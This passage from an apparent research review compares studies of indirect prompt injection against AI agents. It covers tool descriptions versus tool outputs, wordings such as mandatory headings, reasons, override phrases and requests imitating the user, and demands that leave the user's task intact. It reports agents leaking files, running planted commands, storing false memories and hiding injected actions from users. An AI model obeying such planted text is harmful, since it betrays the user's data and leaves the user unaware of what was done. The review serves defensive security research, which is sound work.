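The channel that was riskier for a model in some environments was usually riskier in others too. For each model, the researchers predicted that whichever channel was riskier across three of the four environments would also be riskier in the fourth. They were right in 76.9% of 52 predictions. Always guessing outputs would have been right in 31 of the 52, or about 60%, with three ties. Attacks through the predicted channel succeeded 44.0% of the time, compared with 37.5% for always using outputs and 46.5% for always using the better channel. With only 13 models, the 95% interval for the 6.6-point gain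 over always using outputs runs from −1.5 to 18.2.

Knowing who made a model helped much less. When the researchers predicted a model's riskier channel without any data from its developer, the attacks succeeded 30.5% of the time, less often than if they had always chosen tool outputs. Testing five tasks on both channels first raised the success rate to 44.1%, so a short direct test is a better guide than the developer's name.

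The researchers also tested whether their results depend on the template's wording. On models prone to following instructions in tool descriptions, the full template succeeded in 42.2% of trials. Removing its condition, urgency, stated reason or claim to override other instructions, one at a time, raised the success rate to between 46.7% and 58.3%. The bare instruction, with none of these elements, succeeded in 21.7% of trials. No single element was necessary, but some framing helped. However, these trials only put the payload in descriptions, so we don't know whether another wording would change which channel works better.

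### Why the two papers disagree

Syed and Yasaei base their claim about descriptions on tests in which agent-native models complied in 53.3% of runs when the payload was in a description and 6.7% when it was in an output. For general models, the figures were 46.1% and 16.7%. They present this as a comparison of the same payload in two places, with the same available tools and scoring rule. But the description and output rates come from the unmatched sets of 50 description cases and 24 output cases. The description case printed in the paper redirects an email the user is already sending, while the printed output case tells the agent to drop its task and send data to a stranger.

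The paper's appendix allows a check on how much the difference in text matters, because it gives results for each set of cases with the payload in the user's message:

| | Agent-native models | General models |
|---|---|---|
| Description cases, payload in description | 53.3% | 46.1% |
| Description cases, payload in user message | 60.4% | 90.1% |
| Output cases, payload in output | 6.7% | 16.7% |
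| Output cases, payload in user message | 26.1% | 43.3% |

The description cases succeeded far more often than the output cases even when both used the same channel. For agent-native models, the gap was 46.6 points in tool text and 34.3 points in the user's message, so the channel can explain at most about 12 points of the gap in tool text. For general models, the gap was larger in the user's message (46.8 points) than in tool text (29.4 points), so putting the text in a tool instead of the user's message reduced success by more percentage points for description cases than for output cases.

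This correction is rough, and the answer for general models depends on the scale. Their compliance was 51% of its user-message level when the payload moved to a description and 38% when it moved to an output, which again favours descriptions. For agent-native models the proportions were 88% and 26%. The chat versions are also a problem for this comparison, because a user's own request and a pasted email aren't equivalent starting points. The data suggest that agent-native models may give more weight to descriptions than to outputs, but don't support an eightfold difference.

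The choice of models explains little of the disagreement. Three models appear in both papers, and all three were easier to attack through descriptions in one and through outputs in the other. Syed and Yasaei also ran their models on 379 cases from *MCPTox* (2025), a benchmark of poisoned tool descriptions based on real MCP servers, which gives a third set of description results:

| Payload location and source of cases | GPT-OSS 20B | Llama 3.3 70B | DeepSeek V3 |
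|---|---|---|---|
| Description, Syed and Yasaei's cases | 62.0% | 43.3% | 53.3% |
| Description, MCPTox cases | 20.8% | 1.8% | 10.6% |
| Description, AgentDojo | 30.5% | 4.7% | 46.5% |
| Output, Syed and Yasaei's cases | 8.3% | 33.3% | 1.4% |
| Output, AgentDojo | 42.3% | 32.3% | 50.9% |

Attacks on Llama through tool outputs succeeded at almost the same rate in both papers, but the rate through descriptions ranged from 1.8% to 43.3%. For DeepSeek, the rate through descriptions was similar in the two papers, but the rate through outputs ranged from 1.4% to 50.9%. Differences this large within one channel suggest that the text and the task matter at least as much as the channel. *MCP Security Bench (MSB)* (2025) reports an even wider range for Llama 3.3 70B, from 0% for some types of attack to 98.75% for another.

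Syed and Yasaei checked their ranking of the models against the MCPTox cases and found moderate agreement (a rank correlation of 0.62, with a 95% interval of 0.05 to 0.87). They attribute the lower success rates on those cases to more realistic tool names and a larger set of tools (353 instead of 16).

For Llama, the more effective channel even changed within the second paper. As a check outside AgentDojo, the researchers wrote four simple scenarios and ran each five times per channel on four models. Gemini-3-Flash again followed the payload only in descriptions, and GPT-4.1 again followed it more often in outputs. But Llama complied in 25% of runs with the payload in the output and 75% with it in the description, the opposite of its AgentDojo result. Four scenarios and 20 runs per channel are weak evidence, but they suggest that the more effective channel for a model can change with the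 task or the software around the model.

The same text can also mean different things in different places. The AgentDojo template is a warning that a tool will misbehave unless the agent does something first. The agent reads this warning before using the tool if it is in the description, but if it is in the output, the tool has already run and the warning comes too late to make much sense. This should favour descriptions, so the higher average for outputs is more striking. A template that sounds natural in an output, such as a note about a follow-up step, might favour outputs by more.

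Both papers probably understate how well injections in outputs work relative to those in descriptions, because the agent doesn't always see the output. The model reads every tool description before its first action, and the description stays in its input at every later step. It reads an output only after calling the tool, and neither paper reports how often the agent did so. If the agent called the attacker's tool in 75% of the AgentDojo runs, for example, the 37.5% success rate for outputs would mean that it complied in 50% of the runs where it saw the payload. The 31.5% rate for descriptions would not change. *Where You Inject Matters* reduces this problem in its coding tasks by first running each task three times without an attack, then placing payloads only in files that the agent opened every time.

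Tool descriptions usually appear near the start of the model's input and the latest tool output near the end, so a difference in results between channels could partly be due to position. *Position, Role or Label?* can separate the two effects because it sends the same line either in its real role or as user text with a label, and places it first or last. Neither of the channel papers does this.

Of the two, *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* has the better evidence on outputs and descriptions because it uses the same text and tasks in both, but it tests only one template. The missing experiment would test several templates in tool outputs, tool descriptions and user messages, with the same tasks each time, and record whether the agent read the payload.

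One of Syed and Yasaei's results on descriptions doesn't depend on the mismatched cases. They showed the models the same poisoned descriptions as catalogue text about a tool the models couldn't call, while the legitimate tool remained available. Compliance fell from 53.3% to 25.5% of runs for agent-native models and from 46.1% to 26.3% for general models, so about half of the effect depended on the text belonging to a working tool. They also examined the internal activations of two models, but only on description cases, so that analysis can't explain why descriptions and outputs differ.

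### Defences that cover one channel

A defence can also look better or worse depending on where the tester puts the payload. *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* tests three of AgentDojo's defences on three models in the banking environment. One repeats the user's request to remind the model of its task. Spotlighting puts markers around tool outputs so that the model can recognise them as data. The tool filter works earlier, by withholding some tools and their descriptions from the model.

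| Defence | Attack succeeds, output | Attack succeeds, description | User's task completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.1% | 51.1% | 64.6% |
| Repeating the request | 10.4% | 54.6% | 72.9% |
| Spotlighting | 17.4% | 53.9% | 68.8% |
| Tool filter | 0.0% | 0.0% | 27.1% |

Repeating the request cut the success rate of attacks through tool outputs by more than two fifths but did not lower it for attacks through descriptions. A tester who looked only at outputs would find the defence useful and miss that more than half of the attacks through descriptions still worked. The small increases in the description column may be noise.

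The paper's introduction says that spotlighting, like repetition, substantially reduces attacks through outputs, but its own results show a drop of only 0.7 points with spotlighting. Spotlighting also barely worked on descriptions in this test, which makes sense because it puts no markers around them, but that doesn't explain the result for outputs. The three models tested were also unusually prone to following instructions in descriptions. Across all 13 models, the undefended rates in the banking environment were 38.7% for outputs and 36.4% for descriptions, so the results for these three models may not carry over to the rest.

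The tool filter stopped every attack in both channels, but agents using it completed only 27.1% of the users' tasks. It may have stopped some of the attacks by removing the tools that the injected tasks required.

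## Which wordings do agents follow most often?

In most controlled experiments, agents followed an instruction more often when it was presented as a required step than when it was stated on its own. Few other findings were consistent across experiments. Giving a reason raised compliance sharply in one experiment and not at all in another, and telling the agent to disregard its earlier instructions has both strengthened and weakened attacks.

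An attacker could reword the request in Lena's email without changing what it asks for. The plainest version would name only the budget file and the outside address. Other versions could call the transfer mandatory, require it before the assistant replies, or give a reason for it, such as a company policy. The attacker could also tell the assistant to disregard its earlier instructions, assign it a new role, or imitate a message from the user.

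Five experiments compare these kinds of wording. *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* reworded payloads in tool outputs, and Wu and Lim (2026), in *Decision Hijacking*, did the same with a model that can only choose from a fixed set of actions. Hu, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Log-To-Leak*, compared wordings in tool descriptions. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Your AI, My Shell*, attacked coding editors, in which a model edits files and runs commands. Pulipaka and colleagues tried to make assistants store false memories.

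| Experiment | Where the payload was | Model | Trials per wording | What counted as success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection* | First tool output | GPT-4o-mini | 20 scenarios, one run each | The attacker's target appears in an action tool's arguments |
| Wu and Lim | Tool output | Jev | 510 cases, five calls each | The model picks the attacker's action |
| Hu and colleagues | Tool description | GPT-4o | A set of GitHub tasks, three prompts per phrasing | An extra logging call just before the reply |
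| Liu and colleagues | Coding-rule file | Whichever model the Cursor editor selects | 20 payloads, one run each | The editor runs a command that matches the payload |
| Pulipaka and colleagues | Document supplied by the user | Six models | 700 pairs of document and false memory | The assistant stores a memory with the attacker's meaning |

Only two of the five put the payload in a tool output. A tool description or a coding-rule file is meant to tell the model what to do, so a wording that works there might work less well in an email.

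### Plain requests and framed ones

In the depth study, injected requests succeeded against GPT-4o-mini in 25% of trials when they were worded plainly, 55% when they presented the action as helpful to the user, 60% when they claimed authority, and 75% when they assigned the agent a new role. The plain requests named both the tool and the destination, so the agent didn't ignore them for lack of detail.

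The paper compares the authority wording (60%) with the plain one (25%) and gets p = 0.054, just short of the usual threshold of 0.05. It then estimates how many trials would have been enough. For two success rates p₁ and p₂, the number of trials needed per wording is roughly

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here z₁ = 1.96 limits false positives to 5%, and z₂ = 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. Putting in the two observed rates gives

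n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.24 + 0.1875) / 0.35² ≈ 27.4

or 28 trials per wording. With only 20, the study had about a 67% chance of detecting a gap of this size.

Even 28 trials per wording is probably too few. The paper used Fisher's exact test, which is stricter than the test behind the formula, and a standard correction raises the number to about 33. The formula also assumes that the true gap is the observed 35 points. If the true rates were 60% and 40%, the study would need about 95 trials per wording. Distinguishing the authority wording (60%) from the new-role wording (75%) would take about 150.

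However, Fisher's test doesn't account for every wording being tried on the same 20 scenarios. A paired test would count only the scenarios in which one wording worked and the other failed. For authority against plain wording, its p-value could be anywhere from 0.016 to 0.14, depending on how often both worked in the same scenario, which the published counts don't show. The gap between the plain and new-role wordings still suggests that framing probably helps against GPT-4o-mini, but the study can't rank the framings.

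It's also hard to tell which part of each framing led agents to follow the injected instructions. The authority group reuses payloads from the paper's first experiment, which vary by scenario. Some imitate a system update or a compliance notice, while others announce an override. The new-role wording also makes the action obligatory and places it before the reply to the user, so its 75% rate could be due to the role, the obligation or the timing.

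The breakdown by type of attack doesn't settle this, because each cell contains only four trials. The paper still offers explanations for several of the patterns. For instance, the new-role wording succeeded in all four file-theft scenarios and the plain wording in one. The paper suggests that models associate a data-relaying role with forwarding files, but four trials are far too few to test that idea.

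The paper tested only the authority wording on a second model, Claude Haiku 4.5, which never complied. In 9 of the 20 runs with the payload in the first tool output, Haiku called no tool and so never read the payload. We can't tell whether another wording would have worked.

### Obligation, timing and reasons

Hu and colleagues varied the parts of a directive more systematically. In their attack, the attacker runs an MCP server that offers a logging tool, and an instruction planted in a tool description tells the agent to finish the user's task and then send the user's request and the results to that tool. Every version of the instruction named the tool and directed the agent to use it. The researchers then added up to three more parts: a clause about when to log, a reason such as an audit requirement, and pressure, which was a statement that the agent must not skip the step.

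They tested all eight combinations on GPT-4o, with these success rates:

| | No timing clause | Timing clause |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction only | 12.4% | 26.0% |
| With a reason | 29.8% | 57.6% |
| With pressure | 27.1% | 62.4% |
| With a reason and pressure | 34.3% | 66.8% |

Adding a reason to an instruction with a timing clause raised its success rate by 31.6 points when the instruction had no pressure, but by only 4.4 points when it did. Similarly, adding pressure raised the rate by 36.4 points without a reason and 9.2 with one. Reasons and pressure therefore seem to be substitutes, perhaps because either one is enough to make the logging step look like a requirement. The word "must" wasn't enough by itself, since the most successful version of the bare instruction used it and reached only 12.4%.

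The timing clause had the largest average effect, at 27 points, but the scoring may account for part of it. Hu and colleagues count a success only when the logging call comes after the last legitimate tool call and immediately before the reply. An agent that logs the data halfway through the task has also leaked it, but this counts as a failed injection. A timing clause tells the agent to log at the point the test checks, so it could raise the score without making the agent more willing to log.

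These percentages are also somewhat inflated, because each is the best result among several phrasings. In the main experiment, the full template averaged 62.6% over five prompts on the same server, about the same as the best version with only timing and pressure. Results varied most for prompts with only a timing clause. The two best phrasings of that kind had standard deviations of 17.5 and 14.2 points across three prompts, so the 26.0% in the table is especially uncertain.

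Other models were less sensitive to the wording. Hu and colleagues compared the full template with looser prompts that asked for the logging call after the main task but didn't have to follow the template. On the GitHub server, GPT-4o's success rate rose from 38.4% with the looser prompts to 62.6% with the template. GPT-5's rose from 87.3% to 100%, Claude Sonnet 4's stayed at 99.5%, and GPT-OSS 120B's fell slightly, from 87.0% to 84.9%. A language model wrote the looser prompts too and may have added reasons or pressure unprompted, so they aren't equivalent to the bare instruction. Still, an ablation on Claude Sonnet 4 would probably have found little effect from changing the wording, because almost any version worked.

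Liu and colleagues found a large effect of obligation as well, but none of reasons. Their payloads sat in coding-rule files, which developers download to tell an editor how to write code for a given language or framework. The standard template had a heading that declared a mandatory first step, followed by a request to run certain commands for debugging purposes. The researchers took 20 payloads about collecting data and tested five versions of the template on Cursor, a widely used coding editor:

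| Version | Successes |
|---|---|
| Heading and reason | 15 of 20 |
| Heading only | 17 of 20 |
| Reason only | 0 of 20 |
| Minimal context | 1 of 20 |
| Heading and reason, moved within the file | 19 of 20 |

The paper concludes that removing either the heading or the reason greatly reduced success, but its counts support this only for the heading. The attack succeeded 17 times without the reason and 15 times with it, a difference well within chance.

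The drop from 17 to 0 is far too large to be chance, but it doesn't show what the heading contributed, because the heading makes the step obligatory, puts it first and stands out visually. In the standard template, the text below the heading also tells the editor to run the commands before any other work. It is unclear from the label "reason only" whether that sentence stayed in. If it did, timing and a reason without the heading failed in all 20 attempts, whereas the same pair reached 57.6% in the logging experiment.

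Liu and colleagues ran each test once, and they used Cursor's Auto mode, which picks the underlying model automatically, so different versions may have gone to different models. The resulting noise could easily explain the spread from 15 to 19, but probably not the drop to zero. Auto mode was also the most vulnerable of their five configurations. In one development scenario, the standard template succeeded on 83.4% of all 314 payloads in Auto mode and on 41.1% in GitHub Copilot with Gemini 2.5 Pro.

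The scoring was fairly lenient. A run could count as a success if a fifth of the expected command matched, on the grounds that even a partial attempt shows the editor followed the payload. However, two researchers checked 339 results by hand and agreed with the program's scoring in 99.1% of them. They also found that 89.6% of the successful attacks had run in full. The reason-only version had no successes, which also suggests that the program did not often mistake ordinary development commands for the attacker's.

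The developer's wording of the user task made little difference. The attack succeeded between 15 and 19 times out of 20 across five versions of the request, including one that set a different task and several that didn't mention the rule file, which the editor read anyway.

In both experiments, giving a reason added little once an instruction was marked as required. Without such a mark, the effect of a reason differed between the experiments. The kind of reason may explain the difference. Hu and colleagues tried five reasons, including debugging, and citing compliance worked best when they added only a reason to the bare instruction. Liu and colleagues tested only debugging. The requested action may also matter, if a reason is enough to make agents call a logging tool but not run commands that gather a user's files. Neither experiment varied both the reason and the action.

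The template ablation on AgentDojo is also consistent with a stated reason and urgency substituting for each other, since removing either one alone didn't lower the attack success rate.

### Announced overrides

Telling a model to ignore its previous instructions is the best-known form of prompt injection. Wu and Lim provide the clearest test of this wording's effect, though on an unusual model, TypeSafe AI's Jev. Jev receives a description of a situation and a list of permitted actions, and returns one action and a probability for each permitted action instead of generating text.

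Wu and Lim rebuilt 510 cases from InjecAgent as choices of this kind. In each case, Jev saw the user's request, the action already taken and a tool output containing the payload. It could finish the task, call the user's tool again or call the attacker's tool. The researchers kept the attacker's request fixed in four of their five versions and added an importance marker, an override phrase or both. In the fifth, they rewrote the request in conversational language. Each version had 2,550 calls:

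| Version | Calls in which Jev chose the attacker's action |
|---|---|
| Plain request | 51 |
| With an importance marker | 56 |
| With an override phrase | 0 |
| With both | 0 |
| Conversational rewrite | 34 |

Because Jev chose the attacker's action so rarely, the probabilities are more informative than the choices. In an earlier run, the plain request had raised the average probability of the attacker's action by 0.043 compared with a clean tool output. The override phrase lowered that probability by 0.032 (95% interval 0.014 to 0.060), about three quarters of the earlier increase. Every time Jev chose the attacker's action, the attacker's goal was a false emergency dispatch. With that goal excluded, the override phrase still lowered the average probability by 0.020, so that goal alone doesn't explain the result.

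The other changes in wording had much smaller effects. The importance marker and the conversational rewrite each lowered the average probability by 0.006. In a separate test, introducing the payload as related to the surrounding material lowered the probability by 0.0025 compared with a neutral introduction, while introducing it as directly related raised the probability by 0.0030. The researchers had decided in advance that an effect below 0.02 would have no practical importance.

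Jev may have learned to recognise override phrases as a sign of an attack, but Wu and Lim don't examine how it processes the phrase. Agents that write out their reasoning and tool calls may also behave differently from Jev, which picks from three options. In Zhan and colleagues' original tests, the same phrase strengthened attacks on some LLM agents.

Evidence on other generative models is mixed too. GPT-4o-mini followed the authority wordings, some of which announced an override, more than twice as often as the plain ones. By contrast, Hu and colleagues adapted an older method, Combined Attack, which joins an override phrase to a false claim that the task is finished. It succeeded in only 4.3% of GPT-4o's runs, while their looser prompts reached 38.4% on the same tasks. Combined Attack still affected GPT-4o's behaviour, cutting completion of the users' tasks by 11 points.

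GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini were both released in 2024, so model age alone can't explain this difference. The channel also differed, as did nearly everything else about the text. In the AgentDojo ablation, removing the template's claim to override other instructions made the attack somewhat more successful, which agrees with the results for Jev and GPT-4o. An override phrase is therefore at best an unreliable way to strengthen an attack. No experiment cited here isolates the phrase's effect in the tool outputs of a current generative agent.

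### Requests that seem to come from the user

The highest success rates on recent models come from Pulipaka and colleagues, who compared two quite different ways of planting a false memory. In the first, an invented user review inside the document contained the claim that the attacker wanted stored. The second was a payload found by automated search. One language model proposed templates, another examined the failures and suggested why they had occurred, and the researchers kept the template that worked best on assistants not used in the search. These are the shares of 500 documents after which the assistant stored a false belief or preference about the user:

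| Model | Invented review | Payload found by search |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 3.0% | 99.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 4.2% | 99.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.0% | 64.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.4% | 88.6% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 62.8% | 95.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 79.0% | 96.2% |

The GPT models almost never acted on the review, but they nearly always stored the memory when the payload used the right wording. A model that completely ignores one wording may therefore be highly vulnerable to another. The review worked much better on the three models at the bottom of the table, so indirect wording also poses a risk.

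In a second set-up, a separate program watched the conversation and decided what to store. The review then succeeded at most 5.4% of the time on any model, while the searched payload still succeeded 54% to 86% of the time on five of the six. Part of the review's success on Gemini, Kimi and DeepSeek therefore depended on the model itself controlling the memory tool.

The comparison can't show which feature of the searched payload mattered, because the payload differs from the review in almost every respect and went through many rounds of revision. One of the defences in the same paper provides a clue. The researchers used a second automated search to write a system prompt to block the payload. This prompt warns about a request placed at the end of a document and phrased as if the user had typed it. It tells the model to work out which part of the message the user wrote before saving anything.

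This warning was far more effective than a general one, which told models that documents may contain malicious instructions, to treat those instructions as data, and not to store memories based on a document alone. GPT-5.5 stored the false memory in 94.6% of cases with the general warning and 1.2% with the more specific one. The rate fell from 96.8% to 0.0% for GPT-5.4 and from 89.4% to 0.4% for DeepSeek V4 Pro. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the general warning already stopped every attempt.

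A likely explanation is that the GPT models were following the rule against obeying documents but didn't apply it here because they treated the request as the user's own. The test doesn't prove this, because the specific warning is also much longer and gives more detailed rules about saving memories.

Liu and colleagues show a similar confusion in a coding editor. Gemini 2.5 Pro, running in Cursor, flagged that a planted command would change a sensitive system file and asked the user to review it. But it described the command as part of the user's own instructions and said it would start with that command.

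Imitating the user may be harder in a tool output than in the memory experiment, where the document was part of the user's message and the real request came directly after it. A payload in an email that the assistant fetches is labelled as tool text, which made Syed and Yasaei's models less likely to follow it. The outcome in the memory experiment was also mild. Assistants with a memory are supposed to save facts about their users, and a false preference does no damage until the assistant uses it in a later conversation.

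### Does one account fit all five?

Explicit wording alone does not make agents follow injected instructions reliably. The plain request to GPT-4o-mini, the bare logging instruction to GPT-4o and the minimal version in Cursor all stated what to do, but they succeeded in only 25%, 12.4% and 5% of trials, respectively. Adding a reason helped in the logging experiment but not in the one on coding rules. Jev's results are consistent with open overrides making agents less likely to comply, but GPT-4o-mini's results suggest the opposite.

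The results are better explained if agents tend to comply when an action looks like a required part of their current job. A mandatory heading in a rule file, an audit requirement in a tool description, or a request that seems to come from the user can give this impression. This would explain why a reason and pressure can substitute for each other, and why an override phrase can make compliance less likely, since it presents the new action as conflicting with the agent's job.

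We arrived at this account after seeing the results, and it is loose enough to fit many other results. It also predicts that agents will follow a payload more often when it is presented as related to the task, but such claims hardly affected Jev. And if the action only has to look required, a reason without the heading should have worked at least occasionally in Cursor.

The most effective wording may also depend on the model, as the riskier channel does. For some models, wording could make little difference to the measured results. Claude Haiku 4.5 resisted the only wording that the depth study tried on it, and Claude Sonnet 4 made the logging call under nearly every prompt. The detailed ablations on generative models used GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and a 2025 version of Cursor, where success rates could rise or fall. None of these ablations tested the same set of wordings on several models.

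The requested actions also varied widely across experiments, from saving a preference to running terminal commands, and they affected how often agents complied even when the wording stayed the same. With the payload found by search, Claude Sonnet 4.6 stored 64.2% of the false memories about a user's beliefs and preferences, but only 6.5% of those meant to change an agent's behavior.

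## Does it matter what the injected instruction asks for?

The request itself probably matters, but researchers have tested it less carefully than its wording. Few experiments change only what the injected instruction asks for.

Three properties of the demand could matter. The first is compatibility, which is whether the agent can carry out the demand and still complete the user's task. Lena's assistant can send the budget file and then summarise the meeting, so that demand is compatible. A demand to send the file instead of a summary would be incompatible, because it would replace the task. The second is relevance, which is whether the demand has anything to do with the task. A demand to forward the meeting's agenda would be more relevant than one about the budget. The third is whether the demand adds an action or only changes the arguments or wording of an action the task already needs.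 If the user had asked the assistant to reply to Lena, an attacker could change the address on the reply without adding a tool call.

These properties are hard to separate because they tend to occur together. For instance, an injected instruction to send a reply to the wrong address is almost certain to be both relevant to the task and compatible with it.

### Demands that leave the user's task intact

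A self-published write-up reports that models complied 88.5% of the time with injected demands they could meet alongside the user's task, and 34.4% of the time with demands that replaced it. Both kinds of demand were worded equally calmly. The write-up is unreviewed, and a forum's automated filter rejected it. Its compatible demand was only to include a certain string in the answer.

The research paper with the closest test is *Will the User Ever Know?* (Lee, Kim and Lee, 2026). It tested four models from 2024 and 2025 (Qwen3-235B, Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash) on 949 pairs of user task and injected task from AgentDojo. Lee, Kim and Lee added a clause to each of four existing attack templates, telling the agent to carry out the injected task first and then return to the user's request. The injected task and the rest of the template stayed the same. GPT-4o then judged whether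 each final reply disclosed the injected action.

These are averages over the models:

| Template | ASR without the clause | ASR with the clause | Successes hidden from the user, without | Successes hidden from the user, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain directive | 3.3% | 20.4% | 22% | 56% |
| Imitation system notice | 4.7% | 15.3% | 20% | 60% |
| Urgent note from the user | 30.3% | 39.1% | 71% | 73% |
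| Imitation conversation turns (three models) | 22.2% | 32.5% | 18% | 65% |

The clause raised the attack success rate by 5 to 23 points in all 15 combinations of template and model. The plain directive doesn't tell the agent to drop the user's task, so the experiment compares an explicit instruction to return to that task with no instruction either way. This isn't quite a test of compatible demands against replacing ones. The clause also puts the injected task first. In Hu and colleagues' logging experiment, a clause about timing had the largest average effect of any part of the directive, so the increase here may come from the order of the tasks as much as from telling the agent that it can continue the user's task.

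The effect on whether users learn of the attack is clearer. Lee and colleagues examined 2,087 successful attacks that used the original templates and found that the agent's final reply tends to describe whatever it did last. Of the runs whose reply disclosed the attack, 70.9% had ended straight after the injected task, while 67.7% of the runs whose reply didn't disclose it had gone back to the user's task first. Lena's assistant might send the budget file, then reread the agenda and return a good summary that doesn't mention the file.

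They also built a full attack that combines the clause with an opening that attributes the request to the user. It succeeded in 32% to 55% of trials, depending on the model, and in 47% to 80% of those successes the final reply didn't mention what the agent had done. An attack can succeed often without staying hidden. Imitation conversation turns without the clause worked on Llama in 32.1% of trials but stayed hidden in only 2.6%.

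### Demands related to the user's task

An agent might be more willing to follow an injected instruction that looks like part of its job. *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* proposes that the distance between the demand and the task matters more than the rhetoric around the demand. One of its examples is a demand to secretly copy a stranger on an email when the user only wanted to thank someone. The idea is plausible, but the researchers didn't vary distance separately, and they acknowledge that distance may account for some of the differences they found between types of attack.

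*Context manipulation attacks* (2025) provides more direct evidence from a different channel. It tested putting the attacker's text into the plan of a web agent called Agent-E. On tasks that asked for an opinion, insertions that fitted the task succeeded 94.7% of the time and direct ones 70.7%. On factual tasks, the rates were 18.7% and 0%. Fitting the task helped in both cases, but the kind of task made a much larger difference. An agent has good reason to follow its own plan, so these rates are weak evidence of how it would treat the same text in an email.

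Yang, Bibi and colleagues (2026), in *APEX-Harm*, tested relevance in tool outputs, on recent models. Their agents did investment banking, legal and consulting work in shared workspaces of 115 to 328 files. In the main attacks, the attacker knew three or four keywords from the user's request, such as a company name and the type of analysis, and used them in the names and text of the planted files. An ablation replaced these with generic names and text. Each percentage below comes from 20 cases, run once:

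| Model | ASR, with keywords | ASR, without | Payload read, with keywords | Payload read, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 25% | 30% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 50% | 45% | 85% | 70% |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 60% | 55% | 100% | 95% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 75% | 60% | 95% | 80% |

Yang and colleagues conclude that keywords generally improve both success and exposure. The total counts suggest that exposure explains the whole improvement in success. With keywords, the attacks succeeded in 42 of 80 runs, and the agent read the payload in 76. Without them, the attacks succeeded in 38 runs, and the agent read the payload in 69. In both conditions, the attacks succeeded in 55% of the runs where the agent read the payload. Agents opened a file named after the user's project more often, but there is no sign that they obeyed it more often once they had opened it. The sample is too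 small to rule out a real difference of 10 or 15 percentage points in either direction.

Where the information went seems to have mattered more. Attacks that asked agents to disclose something inside the organisation, through a shared folder or a calendar entry, succeeded substantially more often than attacks that asked them to email it out or put it in a link. Agents often treated internal disclosure as an ordinary part of the work, even when it gave a passphrase to a colleague who had no right to it. An instruction to save the budget file in a folder open to the whole project might therefore work better than one to email it to a stranger.

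A study of automated attacks also suggests that task fit matters, but doesn't isolate its effect. In *Toward Metacognitive One-Shot Indirect Prompt Injection* (Hou, Hou and colleagues, 2026), a language model analysed earlier attacks and used the lessons to write new ones. For successful attacks, it noted the framing, the tone, the fit with the user's task and any suspicious surface features. Compared with attacks through the same channel without the lessons, the new attacks raised success by 23.1 points on Agent Security Bench and by 28.6 points on the researchers' own benchmark. Because the lessons covered all four features and the causes of failed attacks, the study can't show how much of the gain, if any, came from fit.

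### Changing a value instead of adding an action

The 90 cases in *Beyond Instruction Override* all corrupt part of the user's task. In one, the user asks an agent to settle a dispute over a damaged item and base the refund on the platform's order record, which authorises $899.99. The buyer's evidence contains text meant to raise the refund to $1,074.99. The agent already has to issue a refund, so the attack only needs to change the amount.

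Within each case, the researchers kept the harmful outcome fixed and varied what the planted text tried to make the agent believe. They tested five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GLM-5, first without a defence and then with the isolator from DRIFT, which tries to remove injections from tool outputs before the agent reads them:

| What the text targets | In the refund case | ASR, no defence | ASR, with isolator |
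|---|---|---|---|
| The goal | Orders the larger refund | 15.0% | 2.4% |
| The rule for deciding | Claims that policy adds repair costs | 21.2% | 5.4% |
| The consequences | Predicts a chargeback if the refund is smaller | 13.7% | 2.7% |
| The available options | Claims the system can't process a smaller sum | 19.0% | 3.9% |
| The meaning of a record | Claims the recorded sum leaves out repairs | 12.4% | 9.5% |
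| The current facts | Claims the larger sum is authorised | 18.6% | 12.1% |

Without a defence, a direct order was the fourth most effective of the six. An invented policy worked somewhat better, and a claim about what a record means worked slightly worse. These modest differences became large with the isolator, which completely removed about 80% of the direct orders but only about 30% of the false claims about records or facts. The two models examined in detail showed a similar weakness. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted a direct order, it called the text manipulative 69.2% of the time, and GLM-5 did so 37.5% of the time. Both did this least often for false claims about records or facts.

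None of the 90 cases diverts the agent to a separate task, so the benchmark can't show whether corrupting a value is easier than adding an action. The best style of attack within the task may also differ between models. *DIBench* (2026), a benchmark of attacks that push mobile agents towards a wrong choice within the user's task, attributes attack success to six groups of factors, including the app's interface and the type of task. In its tests, text that overrides the task worked better on general open-source models than on specialised or closed ones.

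### Can the text alone show whether a request is legitimate?

A false refund policy looks much like a real one. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026) build a general argument on this observation in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*. They start from contextual integrity, a theory of privacy that treats a flow of information as appropriate if it fits the norms of its setting. Those norms depend on the sender, the recipient, the person the information is about, the type of information, and the conditions for sharing it. The paper extends the theory to actions. Whether the assistant should send the budget file then depends on who asked, who will receive it and what the user has authorised, and the email's text doesn't settle any of these.

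The argument needs three more premises. Useful agents must sometimes act on what other people write, such as an emailed claim that a department head has approved a refund. Agents can't check every such claim before acting. And an attacker can write anything an honest sender could.

Suppose Lena's email states that the user has already agreed to share the budget file. This could be true, or an attacker could have made it up, and everything the assistant can see is the same in both cases. The assistant therefore sends the file with the same probability, p, in both. Its error rate is p when the claim is false and 1 − p when the claim is true. These add up to 1, so at least one is 50% or more. For example, an assistant that sends the file 30% of the time sends it in 30% of these attacks and wrongly withholds it from 70% of honest senders.

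To test how agents handle claims of permission, the researchers wrote 4,200 pairs of business emails. The emails in each pair differ in one clause. In one email it claims that the assistant already has permission to reply, and in the other it says only that an automated reply would be fine. The user either asks only for a summary or asks the assistant to reply where needed. Meta's injection filters Prompt Guard and Prompt Guard 2 scored 0.43 and 0.59 at telling the emails apart, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

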